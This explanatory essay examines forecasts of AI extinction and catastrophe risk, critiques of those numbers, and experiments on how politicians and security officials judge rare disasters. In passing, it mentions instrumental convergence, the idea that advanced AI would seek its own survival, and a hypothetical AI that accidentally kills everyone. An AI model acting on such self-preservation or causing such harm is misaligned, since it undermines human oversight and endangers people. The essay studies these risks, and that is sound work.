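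Another study produced high figures for a much smaller catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 if nobody took further precautions. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something intangible such as democracy. A cyberattack that cost $101 billion and killed nobody would qualify, whereas the tournament's definition required about 800 million deaths. If the 18 risks were independent, there would be an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030, but Saeri and colleagues warn against combining them. A single disaster could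 easily count under several headings.

| Who made the estimate | Event | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction from AI | 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI experts, 2022 | Human extinction from AI | 2100 | 3% (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction, or permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | 5% (median), 16.2% (mean) |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction, or permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | 10% (median), 18.3% (mean) |
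| AI experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% (median) |
| AI experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 10% (median) |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | Human extinction from AI | Within a decade | Over 10% |
| Delphi experts, late 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable harm, from dangerous AI capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |

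*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains why it matters so much which event is being estimated. A process that killed billions and destroyed every major institution would still need another way to reach the scattered survivors to cause extinction.

The two 2026 figures for slow and rapid progress come from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of its standing panel. The same panel also estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster by 2050, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Experts put it at 62% and superforecasters at 70%, so superforecasters don't seem to think AI is generally safer than experts do. In the 2022 tournament, the two groups disagreed mainly about how likely AI is to do harm on the largest scale.

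### Who chose to answer

AI Impacts invited 19,874 people to the latest survey, and about 10% replied. If worried researchers were more willing to answer, the median estimate is too high. Researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to, were probably underrepresented, which could bias the result in either direction. Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should ignore surveys of this kind. The survey's lead author says that people underrate it because they misunderstand its methodology. Even so, with this response rate, the survey better supports the claim that many researchers take the danger seriously than the claim that half of the field puts the risk at 10% or higher.

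The tournament had a similar problem. According to readers who quoted the full report when discussing the organisers' announcement, 42% of the experts but only 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which worry about AI is common. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

AI experts who know more about AI safety tend to be more worried about it, but this doesn't settle which group to trust. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that the least concerned were also the least familiar with AI safety ideas. Of the whole sample, 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Learning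 the arguments may have convinced people, but those who were already worried also had more reason to learn them. The safety researchers in the sample also knew somewhat less than others about ordinary machine learning.

### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasts of AI extinction are too unreliable to guide policy, whoever makes them. They say nobody can justify these probabilities to someone who doubts them, though they don't object to giving probabilities for unique events in general.

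Forecasters usually justify a probability with a reference class, the set of past cases from which they estimate how often an event happens. An insurer, for example, predicts a driver's accidents from the records of similar drivers. Choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. For AI catastrophe, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps to resolve the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it.

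A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to throw up enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. The nearest equivalent for AI is attempts to predict, by comparison with the brain, how much computation a human-level system would need. Those predictions rest on much shakier assumptions, and even a correct one would leave open whether people could control the system.

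Without past cases or a theory, forecasters rely on judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor read tournament participants' reasons and found speculation that anyone might offer, such as an AI that cools the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally kills everyone. Some people who are very worried about AI concede much of this. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that a 10% chance of extinction within a decade was not unreasonable, but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

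People trust judgement when it has a good record, as they do with superforecasters on geopolitics. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that claims about AI extinction must be falsifiable to count as scientific. Hubinger's forecast can't meet that standard by itself, because humanity would probably survive the ten years even if he were right. The same is true of any single forecast of 10%, so testing a forecaster requires many forecasts.

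Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even many forecasts would not reveal someone who exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. The two forecast different sets of events, whose probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million events before the accurate forecaster was 95% likely to have the better score under the logarithmic rule, a common way to grade forecasts.

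The number of events needed depends heavily on the set-up. If both forecasters predict the same events, luck affects their scores in much the same way, and roughly 100,000 events are enough. If every event has a true probability below 1%, about 1,100 are enough. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none happens, their forecasts look suspect, because there was only a 5% chance of that if 1% was right. Researchers could therefore detect a habit of exaggerating the probability of rare events, given enough questions about them. But a forecaster who passed such a test on earthquakes and coups might still be wrong about AI, so the objection about reference classes is stronger.

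Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring pushes estimates upwards. The logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty to someone who assigns 0% to an event that then happens, so Narayanan and Kapoor think an unsure forecaster does best to report the high end of what seems possible. But such rules reward a forecaster for reporting the mean of their uncertain estimates, as the pair acknowledge in a footnote. The mean may be well above the forecaster's typical guess, but it is the right figure for calculating an expected loss.

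### Acting without a number

Defenders of forecasting reply that a government that refuses to state a probability still acts on one. If it turns down the $10 billion precaution described earlier, which would remove a tenth of the risk, it is acting as if the chance of catastrophe were below 1 in 43,000, or as if the precaution would not work as promised. An official who calls the danger "negligible" also has some range of probabilities in mind, but other people don't know what it is and can't later show that it was too low.

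This reply also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor. They say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk, which compares the probability of catastrophe with and without restrictions. A reader commenting on their essay objected that if nobody can forecast the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it.

But the reply doesn't make the published numbers more accurate. A decision implies only that the probability is above or below some level, and a government can act on that without believing that the figure is 3%. The reply also doesn't address Narayanan and Kapoor's political argument. They hold that a state should not limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions must justify their estimates. Price puts the burden of proof on those who dismiss the danger.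 The two positions conflict over a ban on releasing AI models openly, but much less over public funding for safety research, which restricts nobody.

Numbers can also help people find out why they disagree. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments about AI that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists disagreed about what will happen and what causes what, but seldom about present facts. The AI researcher Yann LeCun expects people to develop countermeasures as the technology spreads, as they have before, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks that a first serious failure could be the last. Evidence could in principle narrow this sort of disagreement, unlike a clash of values.

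### How the question changes the answer

The strongest evidence that these numbers are fragile comes from a side survey of the public that the tournament's organisers ran. When people answered in percentages, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5%. When they answered in odds ("1 in X"), it was reportedly about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower. A reader cites this drop in the discussion of the organisers' announcement, and an employee of the institute, speaking personally, confirms that its size surprised the team.

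The odds format may not be the only cause, because it came with examples of very unlikely events. Participants in that discussion disagreed about which mattered more, and either explanation is plausible. Most percentages people see in everyday life are between about 5% and 95%, while odds usually describe events like winning the lottery or being struck by lightning. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely might therefore say 1% in one format and 1 in 10 million in the other, and mean the same thing by both.

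The employee expected a smaller effect among experts, who mostly had settled views, and among superforecasters, who are used to small probabilities. That is reasonable, but a smaller effect could still be large. If a change of format cut the experts' 3% a hundredfold, to 0.03%, the effect would be thousands of times weaker than it was for the public and would still change the debate greatly. An official who wanted to rely on the 3% would do well to have the experiment run on experts first. But even 0.03% is about 13 times the break-even probability of 1 in 43,000, while 1 in 15 million is far below it.

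Multiple-choice answers raise the same concern. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at a public talk by Soares, who argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. The lowest of their seven options was "Under 5%", so people who put the chance at 4% and at 1 in 10 million would give the same answer. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median moved from the 40–60% option to the 60–80% option. Of those who had heard little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, so many newcomers changed their minds in only about an hour. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. The audience had chosen to attend, so their high estimates don't reflect public opinion. The experts' steadier answers support the employee's guess that a change of format would affect experts less, though ten people are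 too few to show it.

### How the forecasters did on nearer events

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across this result and three benchmark tests, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

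The finding weakens the superforecasters' low estimate, because the median expert in the institute's 2026 survey thought that rapid progress would make an AI catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely as slow progress would. But it doesn't show that experts are also closer to the truth about extinction. The four AI results are hardly independent, since the unexpected improvement of one technology, large language models, explains most or all of them. The superforecasters could also have misjudged how fast AI would improve without being wrong about whether people can control it.

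Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and experts missed by more than superforecasters on both examples the institute gives. The typical forecaster in either group did no better than a simple extrapolation of current trends. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still didn't clearly beat that extrapolation.

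The institute found almost no correlation between how accurate people were on these questions and how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was, so the results give an official no reason to prefer the high or the low estimates of long-run risk. The next questions resolve in 2030, and they may not help much either. According to a passage of the report that a reader quoted, the participants who were most and least concerned about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. If both sides expect the same things to happen before 2030, seeing them happen won't show which side is right about 2100.

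### Choosing with a range of estimates

The easiest way to handle estimates that range from well under 1% to over 10% is to average them. Giving the tournament's experts and superforecasters equal weight produces a 1.7% chance of extinction by 2100. Someone who gave the superforecasters nine times as much weight as the experts would still get 0.64%, because a high estimate like the experts' 3% adds a good deal to the average even at a small weight. For the same reason, an official who thought every researcher in the AI Impacts survey equally likely to be right should calculate an expected loss from the mean of 18.3% rather than the median of 10%.

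Probabilities can be averaged only if they refer to the same event, so an estimate of extinction by 2100 can't be averaged with an estimate of $100 billion of damage by 2030. And if most forecasters share a bias, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect, adding more of them doesn't remove it. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* describes an extreme case, in which researchers put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models and got an answer of 10%, the same as the latest human median. Counting the models as 241 more experts would be a mistake, because they learned from human writing, which probably includes these same estimates.

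An official might instead act on the upper part of the range, reasoning that preparing too little for extinction is worse than preparing too much. This makes most sense for a precaution that is cheap and easy to reverse. As a general rule, it makes policy depend on the most alarmed forecaster, and Field cites an estimate of 99% from Yampolskiy. The rule also has to apply to the dangers of the precaution itself, so an official who takes the highest estimate of the risk from AI should also take the highest estimate of the risk from falling behind a hostile rival, and the two may cancel out.

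It is often better to start by checking which measures the disagreement affects. An official can choose the $10 billion precaution that removes a tenth of the risk without deciding which group to believe, because it is worth buying on either group's median. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 160 times its break-even probability. The official does have to decide whom to believe about a trillion-dollar measure that removes 1% of the risk, which breaks even at 2.3% and so is just worth buying on the experts' median but clearly not worth buying on the superforecasters'.

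Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, found such a case when he used the tournament's forecasts about engineered pandemics to study whether speeding up science does more good than harm. By his estimate, the experts' forecasts implied an annual extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' did. In one version of his model, the experts' figures make faster science a mistake if humanity's future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare, while the superforecasters' figures make that threshold vastly higher. He leans towards the superforecasters, but he gives both results, so readers who disagree can see what the experts' figures imply.

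Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend policies that suit a range of estimates, but they want ones that do some good even if the risk is negligible. That test is stricter, and the $10 billion precaution could fail it if it did nothing except prevent extinction. The test also favors the forecasters with low estimates. If the true chance is 10%, a government that adopts only measures that would be worthwhile at a chance near zero will leave out others worth many times their cost.

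A probability of catastrophe alone doesn't show how much a policy would change the risk. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of an asteroid that everyone expects to be deflected. The chance of an impact is close to zero, but only because people will act, so it would be absurd to cite the low figure as a reason to do nothing. A superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% for AI may similarly be low because the forecaster expects governments to step in.

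Saeri and colleagues asked experts for two sets of estimates, one with no further precautions and one in which governments and companies took practical, cost-effective steps. For cyberattacks and weapons, the estimated chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 fell from 21% to 12%, which would mean the steps removed about 43% of the risk. An official can put a figure like that into the break-even formula, but the researchers deliberately left the steps vague, so each expert may have imagined a different policy. The official would need a separate estimate for the policy under consideration.

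## Whether officials judge rare catastrophes as the public does

A good estimate of the chance of a catastrophe helps only if officials use it. Most experiments on rounding to zero and probability neglect used students, homeowners or online volunteers, and a minister or a general might not behave the same way.

Much of political science expects officials to judge better than the public does. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, describe a common assumption that politicians decide more purposefully and strategically than citizens. Officials have advisers, good information and careers that suffer when things go wrong. Kuehnhanss, Heyndels and Hilken (2015), in *Choice in politics*, add that experts know more about their field and organise that knowledge better, so they can consider more of a problem at once.

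Other researchers expect officials to do worse, because the personalities of people who seek office, and the conditions they work in, may exaggerate ordinary errors. Officials also take risks whose harms fall mostly on other people. Kuehnhanss and colleagues think this distance might help officials judge a risk calmly or lead them to give it too little weight.

Experience probably helps officials less with catastrophes than with ordinary business. A finance minister learns every year whether the revenue forecast was right, but a minister who ignores a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of disaster will almost certainly leave office without any sign that this was a mistake. Kuehnhanss and colleagues also suggest that officials analyse a problem properly when it looks serious and go by instinct when it looks trivial. Officials may therefore judge a remote danger by instinct, because it can easily look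 trivial.

### Experiments on politicians

Sheffer and colleagues gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians were more inclined than other people to persist with a failing course because they had already spent money on it, and to keep whichever policy the researchers presented as the status quo. The wording of a risky choice also strongly affected the politicians' decisions.

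The standard test of whether wording affects choices describes a disease that will kill 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and another has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the certain programme, but when told that 400 people will die under it, most prefer the gamble, although the outcomes are the same. Sheffer and Loewen (2019), in *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, gave a modified version to 440 serving local politicians in the United States, and the wording changed their choices too. Kuehnhanss and colleagues gave students and professionals similar problems about economic policy, and found that the education and work experience governments look for when recruiting officials did not make people noticeably less susceptible to the wording.

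Politicians compared more favorably with other people in two other experiments. Linde and Vis (2017), in *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*, tested Dutch members of parliament, partly with real rewards. The members departed from expected utility theory, which weights outcomes by their probabilities, in the direction that prospect theory predicts, but somewhat less than other people do. *How politicians make decisions under risk* also reports that politicians violated expected utility theory but appeared more rational than students. One of its tests was for the common ratio effect, a violation in which people who prefer a certain prize to a larger but uncertain one switch to the larger prize when both chances shrink in the same proportion.

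The political scientist Joshua Kertzer tried to settle the general question by collecting 26 studies in which researchers had run the same randomised experiment on ordinary people and on political elites, including politicians, civil servants and military officers. He found that the treatment affected the two groups significantly differently in only 19 of 162 comparisons, after correcting for the number of tests. *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) confirms this result.

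Guntermann and Lenz doubt that Kertzer's result shows as much as it seems to. They set aside 23 comparisons that were not real tests of a political treatment. Of the remaining 139 treatments, only 28 had a significant effect on the public and only 30 had one on the elites. If a treatment changes nobody's answers, the two groups will look alike however differently they think. Among the 28 treatments that did affect the public, the groups differed in 12, or 43%. That figure may overstate how often the groups differ, because choosing treatments with a clear effect on one group favours those in which luck exaggerated the effect. Many of the elite samples were also small, so the studies may have missed real differences. Kertzer's result makes it unlikely that officials think in a fundamentally different way from the public, but it can't show that they respond to a small chance of disaster as homeowners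 do.

### Dutch councillors and the size of a problem

A survey of 211 elected councillors from the larger Dutch municipalities, about a fifth of those invited, tested whether politicians judge how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. Some councillors estimated the chance of an earthquake in the northern province of Groningen, and others estimated the chance of a natural disaster in the eastern half of the country, which includes Groningen. The first group gave higher estimates, although a disaster somewhere in the region can't be less likely than the same disaster in one part of it.

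This result is weak. The difference was barely significant, and only on a one-sided test. Gas extraction causes the earthquakes in Groningen, so a councillor could reasonably expect one without counting it as a natural disaster.

The councillors also read about a strong-willed woman and ranked three descriptions of her by likelihood: bank employee, active feminist, and both. Of the 186 who answered, 72% ranked "both" above at least one of the other two, which is an error because she cannot be likelier to be both than to be either one. This result is less bad than it looks, because four of the six possible rankings contain the error, so people ranking at random would make it 67% of the time.

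The clearest finding is that the size of a problem had little effect on how councillors judged it. Half of them read that 23 people were causing a nuisance in their municipality, and the other half read that there were 53. The first group rated the problem's importance 4.88 out of 6 and the second group 4.75, and their proposed budgets did not differ. Yet when the researchers asked directly, the same councillors thought that the budget should reflect the number of people. They seem to have understood the principle but, like the people who would pay about the same to insure against very different risks, had no second figure for comparison. An official whose briefing contains only one probability may have the same difficulty.

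### What security officials were certain about

The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman collected the largest body of evidence on officials' own estimates. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), he surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials at four defence colleges between 2015 and 2023. They came from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, and over 90% of most classes took part. Each official read 30 to 40 statements and estimated the chance that each was true. Most were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and the others were forecasts.

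| Official's answer | How often the statement was true |
|---|---|
| 95% | 62% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 80% | 55% |
| 10% | 32% |
| "Almost certain" | 68% |
| "Remote chance" | 12% |

Officials gave 6,835 answers of exactly 0% or 100%, about 14% of their numerical answers, and more than a quarter of these were wrong. Friedman combines the two answers, so his figure doesn't show how often statements given a 0% chance turned out to be true. That rate was probably below a quarter, because officials were generally more accurate when they thought a statement was false than when they thought it was true. Even so, an official's saying there is no chance of something isn't enough reason to believe it.

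The public was about as overconfident as the officials. Friedman compared the officials with 775 people recruited online, who took the same survey as one of the American classes. When the online group gave a statement an 80% chance of being true, it was true 55% of the time, the same rate as for the officials. Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025) reports that he has found similar overconfidence among undergraduates, master's students and financial professionals.

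Friedman's results do not imply that catastrophes officials call impossible happen 10% or 25% of the time, because many of his statements were true, whereas nearly all statements like "an asteroid will destroy a city this year" are false. An official who gave no chance to each of 10,000 independent disasters, when each had a chance of 1 in 10,000, would be wrong about one of them on average. That record might be excellent by the survey's standards, but the one disaster could still be terrible for the people it struck.

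Rounding a small chance down to zero would barely change a person's Brier score, Friedman's main measure of accuracy. The score is the average squared gap between the person's probabilities and the truth, which counts as 1 if a statement is true and 0 if it is false, so lower scores are better. If an event's true chance is p, calling it impossible adds p² to the expected score compared with giving the correct probability. For a 3% chance, this is 0.0009. The average official scored 0.280, which is worse than the 0.250 that anyone can get by answering 50% to everything. An official could therefore round every small chance to zero and still look well calibrated compared with their colleagues.

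Friedman's remedy has the same problem. Officials who spent two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier classes before they began had a better average score (0.274) than those who did not (0.291). Nearly all of the gain came from giving less extreme answers. Friedman advises officials who think an outcome unlikely to treat its chance as closer to 40% than 10%. That is sensible for questions like those in the survey, but an official who applied it to an asteroid strike would exaggerate the danger enormously. For rare disasters, officials need to distinguish 1 in 100 from 1 in 100,000, and they don't learn to do that by moving every answer towards the middle.

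Friedman also stresses that he measured quick intuitions, and that officials may do better when they work together on a real problem. He cites a study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes that found underconfidence in 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit. Other studies of real intelligence judgments have found overconfidence, or a mixture of the two. But Friedman argues that first impressions influence later analysis, and that senior officials often decide without much analysis.

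None of these findings directly shows how officials respond when they read that a catastrophe has a 1% or 3% chance. The disease problem uses chances of one-third and two-thirds. The two experiments that favoured politicians report departures from expected utility theory in general, not for tiny probabilities in particular, and Kertzer was not looking for studies of tiny probabilities. Friedman's officials and the Dutch councillors did give probabilities of a few percent or less, and the councillors' answers to the earthquake and disaster questions averaged about 5%. But these were their own estimates, and they did not have to decide how much to spend on prevention.

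The idea that officials round small chances to zero, or panic about them, as often as homeowners do is an extrapolation. It is reasonable, since officials share many other errors with the public and any advantage they have seems modest. A better test would tell officials that the same disaster has a 3%, 0.3% or 0.03% chance of happening and ask what they would pay to prevent it.

### Two meanings of "not on my watch"

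Even an official who judged probabilities perfectly might underreact or overreact to a small one, because the official's interests differ from the public's. An official who thinks the disaster will probably come after their term may put off dealing with it, while one who is determined to avoid blame may treat a 1% chance as a certainty.

The break-even formula, C / (r × L), shows how the same incentives can produce both. For an official who cares only about their career, C becomes c, the unpopularity of the precaution, and L becomes b, the blame for a disaster. The official acts only if the chance of a disaster during their term is above c / (r × b), where r is still the share of the risk that the precaution removes.

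An official is considering a precaution that would halve the risk of a catastrophe. If the blame for the catastrophe would be 200 times as bad for the official as complaints about the precaution, the official acts when the chance of catastrophe is above 1%. If hardly anyone would notice the precaution, and the blame would be 20,000 times as bad as the complaints, the threshold falls to 1 in 10,000. The 3% forecast for AI, spread evenly over time, comes to about 1 in 600 over a four-year term, so the official ignores it in the first case and acts on it in the second. The number of people who would die affects the decision only by changing how bad the blame would be.

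Experiments give this account some support. Linde and Vis found that Dutch members of parliament judged gains and losses more by votes than by policy. Sheffer and Loewen reminded some of the American politicians in their study that their choice was public and might affect an election. The reminder made them take more risks, but only if they wanted to be re-elected.

One might expect the reverse from people who were afraid of blame. It fits better with putting off precautions, because an official who refuses to pay for one is gambling, avoiding a certain cost that voters can see but accepting a chance of something much worse. But the disease problem involved odds of about one in three, far higher than those of a one-in-a-hundred catastrophe, and the politicians were not choosing between a cost now and a disaster after they had left office.

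### The one percent doctrine

The best-known example of treating a small chance as a certainty is a remark that the journalist Ron Suskind attributes to Dick Cheney, the US vice president at the time of the September 11 attacks. According to Suskind, Cheney said that if there was even a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to treat it as a certainty in deciding how to respond. Suskind got the remark from a source, probably George Tenet, then director of the CIA, so Cheney's exact meaning is uncertain.

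One can defend the remark as a rough calculation of expected loss. If a nuclear weapon in a city killed 100,000 people, the loss at $13 million a life would be $1.3 trillion, and a 1% chance of it would be an expected loss of $13 billion. That justifies a very large effort to find out what the scientists were doing, and waiting for proof would have been foolish.

A 1% chance of a $1.3 trillion loss is an expected loss of $13 billion. If officials do respond as though the attack were certain, they would consider a trillion-dollar war that prevented it good value, even though the war would cost about 77 times the expected loss. The doctrine leads to the right decision about precautions cheap enough to be worth buying at 1%, and about those too expensive to buy even against a certain attack. It leads to the wrong decision about precautions with a break-even probability between 1% and 100%, where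 officials most need to know the odds.

Sunstein's objection to any general rule of precaution also applies to the doctrine, because a war can easily have more than a 1% chance of ending in disaster too. Friedman says that senior members of the Bush administration made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks of invading Iraq, and assumed that American forces could easily stabilise the country. If so, people in the same government responded fully to a threat with a 1% chance and gave almost no weight to a risk that was probably much larger. But Cheney's remark was not about Iraq, and it doesn't prove that the doctrine caused the war.

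A low threshold is especially dangerous when officials tend to believe what others suggest to them. Friedman tested for this by asking some officials for the chance that the terrorist group ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and others for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more than ISIS. The two average answers should add up to 100%. Across 280 such pairs of questions, they added up to 110%. Five extra percentage points on each answer matter little when the threshold is 50%, but they would put almost any threat above a 1% threshold as soon as someone asked about it.

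### When officials delay and when they overreact

One remark is not enough to establish whether Cheney feared blame, felt responsible for preventing another attack or thought the stakes were enormous. But the circumstances strongly favored overreaction. An attack had just happened, another could come at any time, and the public would then have wanted to know who had ignored the warning. Taxpayers, soldiers and foreigners would bear the burden of a strong response, and much of it would come later.

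Delay is more tempting when the precaution takes longer to work than the official expects to stay in office. A minister with four years left who starts a ten-year flood barrier project will face the expense and disruption but leave office before the barrier protects anyone. If the danger also builds slowly and has no obvious culprit, as with climate change, voters may never connect a particular loss with a minister's decision. Politicians in Sheffer and colleagues' experiments were unusually attached to the status quo, which would make delay easier still.

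A written warning can move an official from delay to overreaction even when the odds haven't changed. The official can no longer safely claim that nobody could have known, because an inquiry might find the memo. This gives advisers a reason to warn about everything, so that they can't be blamed, and gives officials a reason not to ask for estimates they would rather not have on file.

Officials can also be blamed only if someone survives to blame them, so fear of blame may be strong for an attack that kills thousands but gives them no reason to prevent human extinction. An official who thought only about blame would work harder to stop an AI system from killing a thousand people than from killing everyone.

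## What near misses and quiet years teach officials

Officials also judge a warning against their own experience, which for a rare disaster is usually years in which nothing happened. Suppose a new minister reads that a dam has a 1% chance of failing each year. If that is right, there is an 82% chance that an engineer who has run the dam for 20 years has never seen it fail. The engineer's experience is consistent with the briefing, but the two are still likely to judge the risk differently, because people who read that a loss is unlikely tend to give it too much weight, as most did in Kahneman and Tversky's experiments, while people who learn the odds by watching tend to give it too little.

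### Reading the odds and sampling them

*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared the two ways of learning with 100 students at the Technion in Israel. Half of the students read descriptions of pairs of gambles, including the odds. The others saw two buttons on a screen, one for each gamble, and each press showed them one outcome of that gamble. They could press as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for real money. Each student was given three of the six pairs.

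One problem offered a choice between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The certain loss is slightly better on average, and 64% of the students who read the odds chose it, compared with 28% of those who pressed the buttons. Across the six problems, the share of students who chose the option with the better average result differed between the groups by an average of 36 percentage points. In every problem, the difference was in the direction expected if the students who pressed the buttons underweighted the rare outcome.

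This happened largely because the students saw so few outcomes. The median was 15 presses per problem, or about seven for each button, and seven draws from a gamble with a 10% chance of a loss will include no loss 48% of the time. Even people who draw more often are more likely to see too few rare events than too many. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from that gamble, about 392 will see fewer than the average of two losses, and only 323 will see more. In the experiment, 78% of students saw the rare event less often than expected, and this affected their choices. All 12 students who saw fewer of the 32-point losses than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13.

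Students also relied more on recent draws than on earlier ones. The second half of their draws predicted 75% of their final choices, and the first half only 59%. A rare event is unlikely to be among the last few outcomes a person has seen, so someone who relies on those may underweight it even after watching for a long time. An official who did the same would give a flood 15 years ago less weight than the dry years since.

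Researchers disagree about whether small samples alone explain the result. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) describes Fox and Hadar's view that people see the rare event too seldom, but argues that people underweight it more than this would explain. If Fox and Hadar are right, showing the engineer the records of several thousand similar dams should correct the mistake. If people also underweight rare events they have seen, a longer record may not be enough.

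The experiment counted any event with a probability of 20% or less as rare, and the lowest probability was 2.5%, so it can't show how people treat a chance of 1 in 10,000. But small samples must be a bigger problem for rarer events. Officials also can't enlarge their sample of years, as the students could have enlarged theirs by pressing the buttons more often.

Hertwig and colleagues suggest that the difference may explain some disagreements between doctors and parents about vaccines. A parent may read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after a particular vaccination, while the doctor knows the same figure but has vaccinated many children without seeing a seizure. An adviser who has just read a forecast of disaster and a minister who has heard such forecasts for ten years without the disaster happening might disagree for the same reason, even if they accept the same probability.

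### How much a quiet run reveals

Quiet years are some evidence that a risk is low. This evidence is stronger the less likely those years would have been if the risk were high.

| Annual chance of disaster | Chance of a quiet four-year term | Chance of ten quiet years | Chance of a quiet 30-year career |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 81% | 60% | 21% |
| 1 in 100 | 96% | 90% | 74% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.6% | 99% | 97% |

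An official who retires after 30 years without a disaster has good reason to doubt that the annual chance was 1 in 20, because 30 quiet years would then have been unlikely. But the official can barely tell from those years whether the chance was 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. Thirty quiet years are 97% likely at the lower rate and 74% likely at the higher one, so they favour the lower rate by only about 1.3 to 1. If the official began by thinking the two rates equally likely, their confidence in the lower one should rise from 50% to about 57%.

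The same arithmetic applies to a homeowner who thinks of cancelling flood insurance after ten dry years. Even on a 100-year flood plain, ten dry years are 90% likely, so they give little reason to cancel. People seem to draw this kind of conclusion after a lucky escape. Newswise describes a 2011 study by Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and Matthew Cronin, in which members of the public and professional risk experts made choices about flood insurance. In both groups, those who had escaped flood damage by chance chose less insurance than those without such an escape, and some chose none. People who had escaped a hurricane by chance were also less willing to evacuate from the next one.

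These were choices in a study, and owners of real policies may cancel for other reasons, such as the price. Field evidence on evacuation is also less discouraging. In 1996, people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Research by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, which Dillon cites in *Close encounters*, found that this unnecessary evacuation played only a minor part in people's decisions about whether to leave again when Hurricane Fran approached later that year.

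### Judging a lucky mission as a success

Officials should learn more from a near miss than from a quiet year, because a near miss shows that a danger arose and almost caused harm. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a failed one, or one that escaped failure partly by luck. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both higher than the manager whose mission failed.

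If two managers took the same risks and only one was lucky, an organisation that promotes the lucky one and dismisses the other is rewarding luck. The promoted manager then has no reason to be more careful next time. The NASA staff who took part made this error despite their experience in an organisation where a small mistake can destroy a mission.

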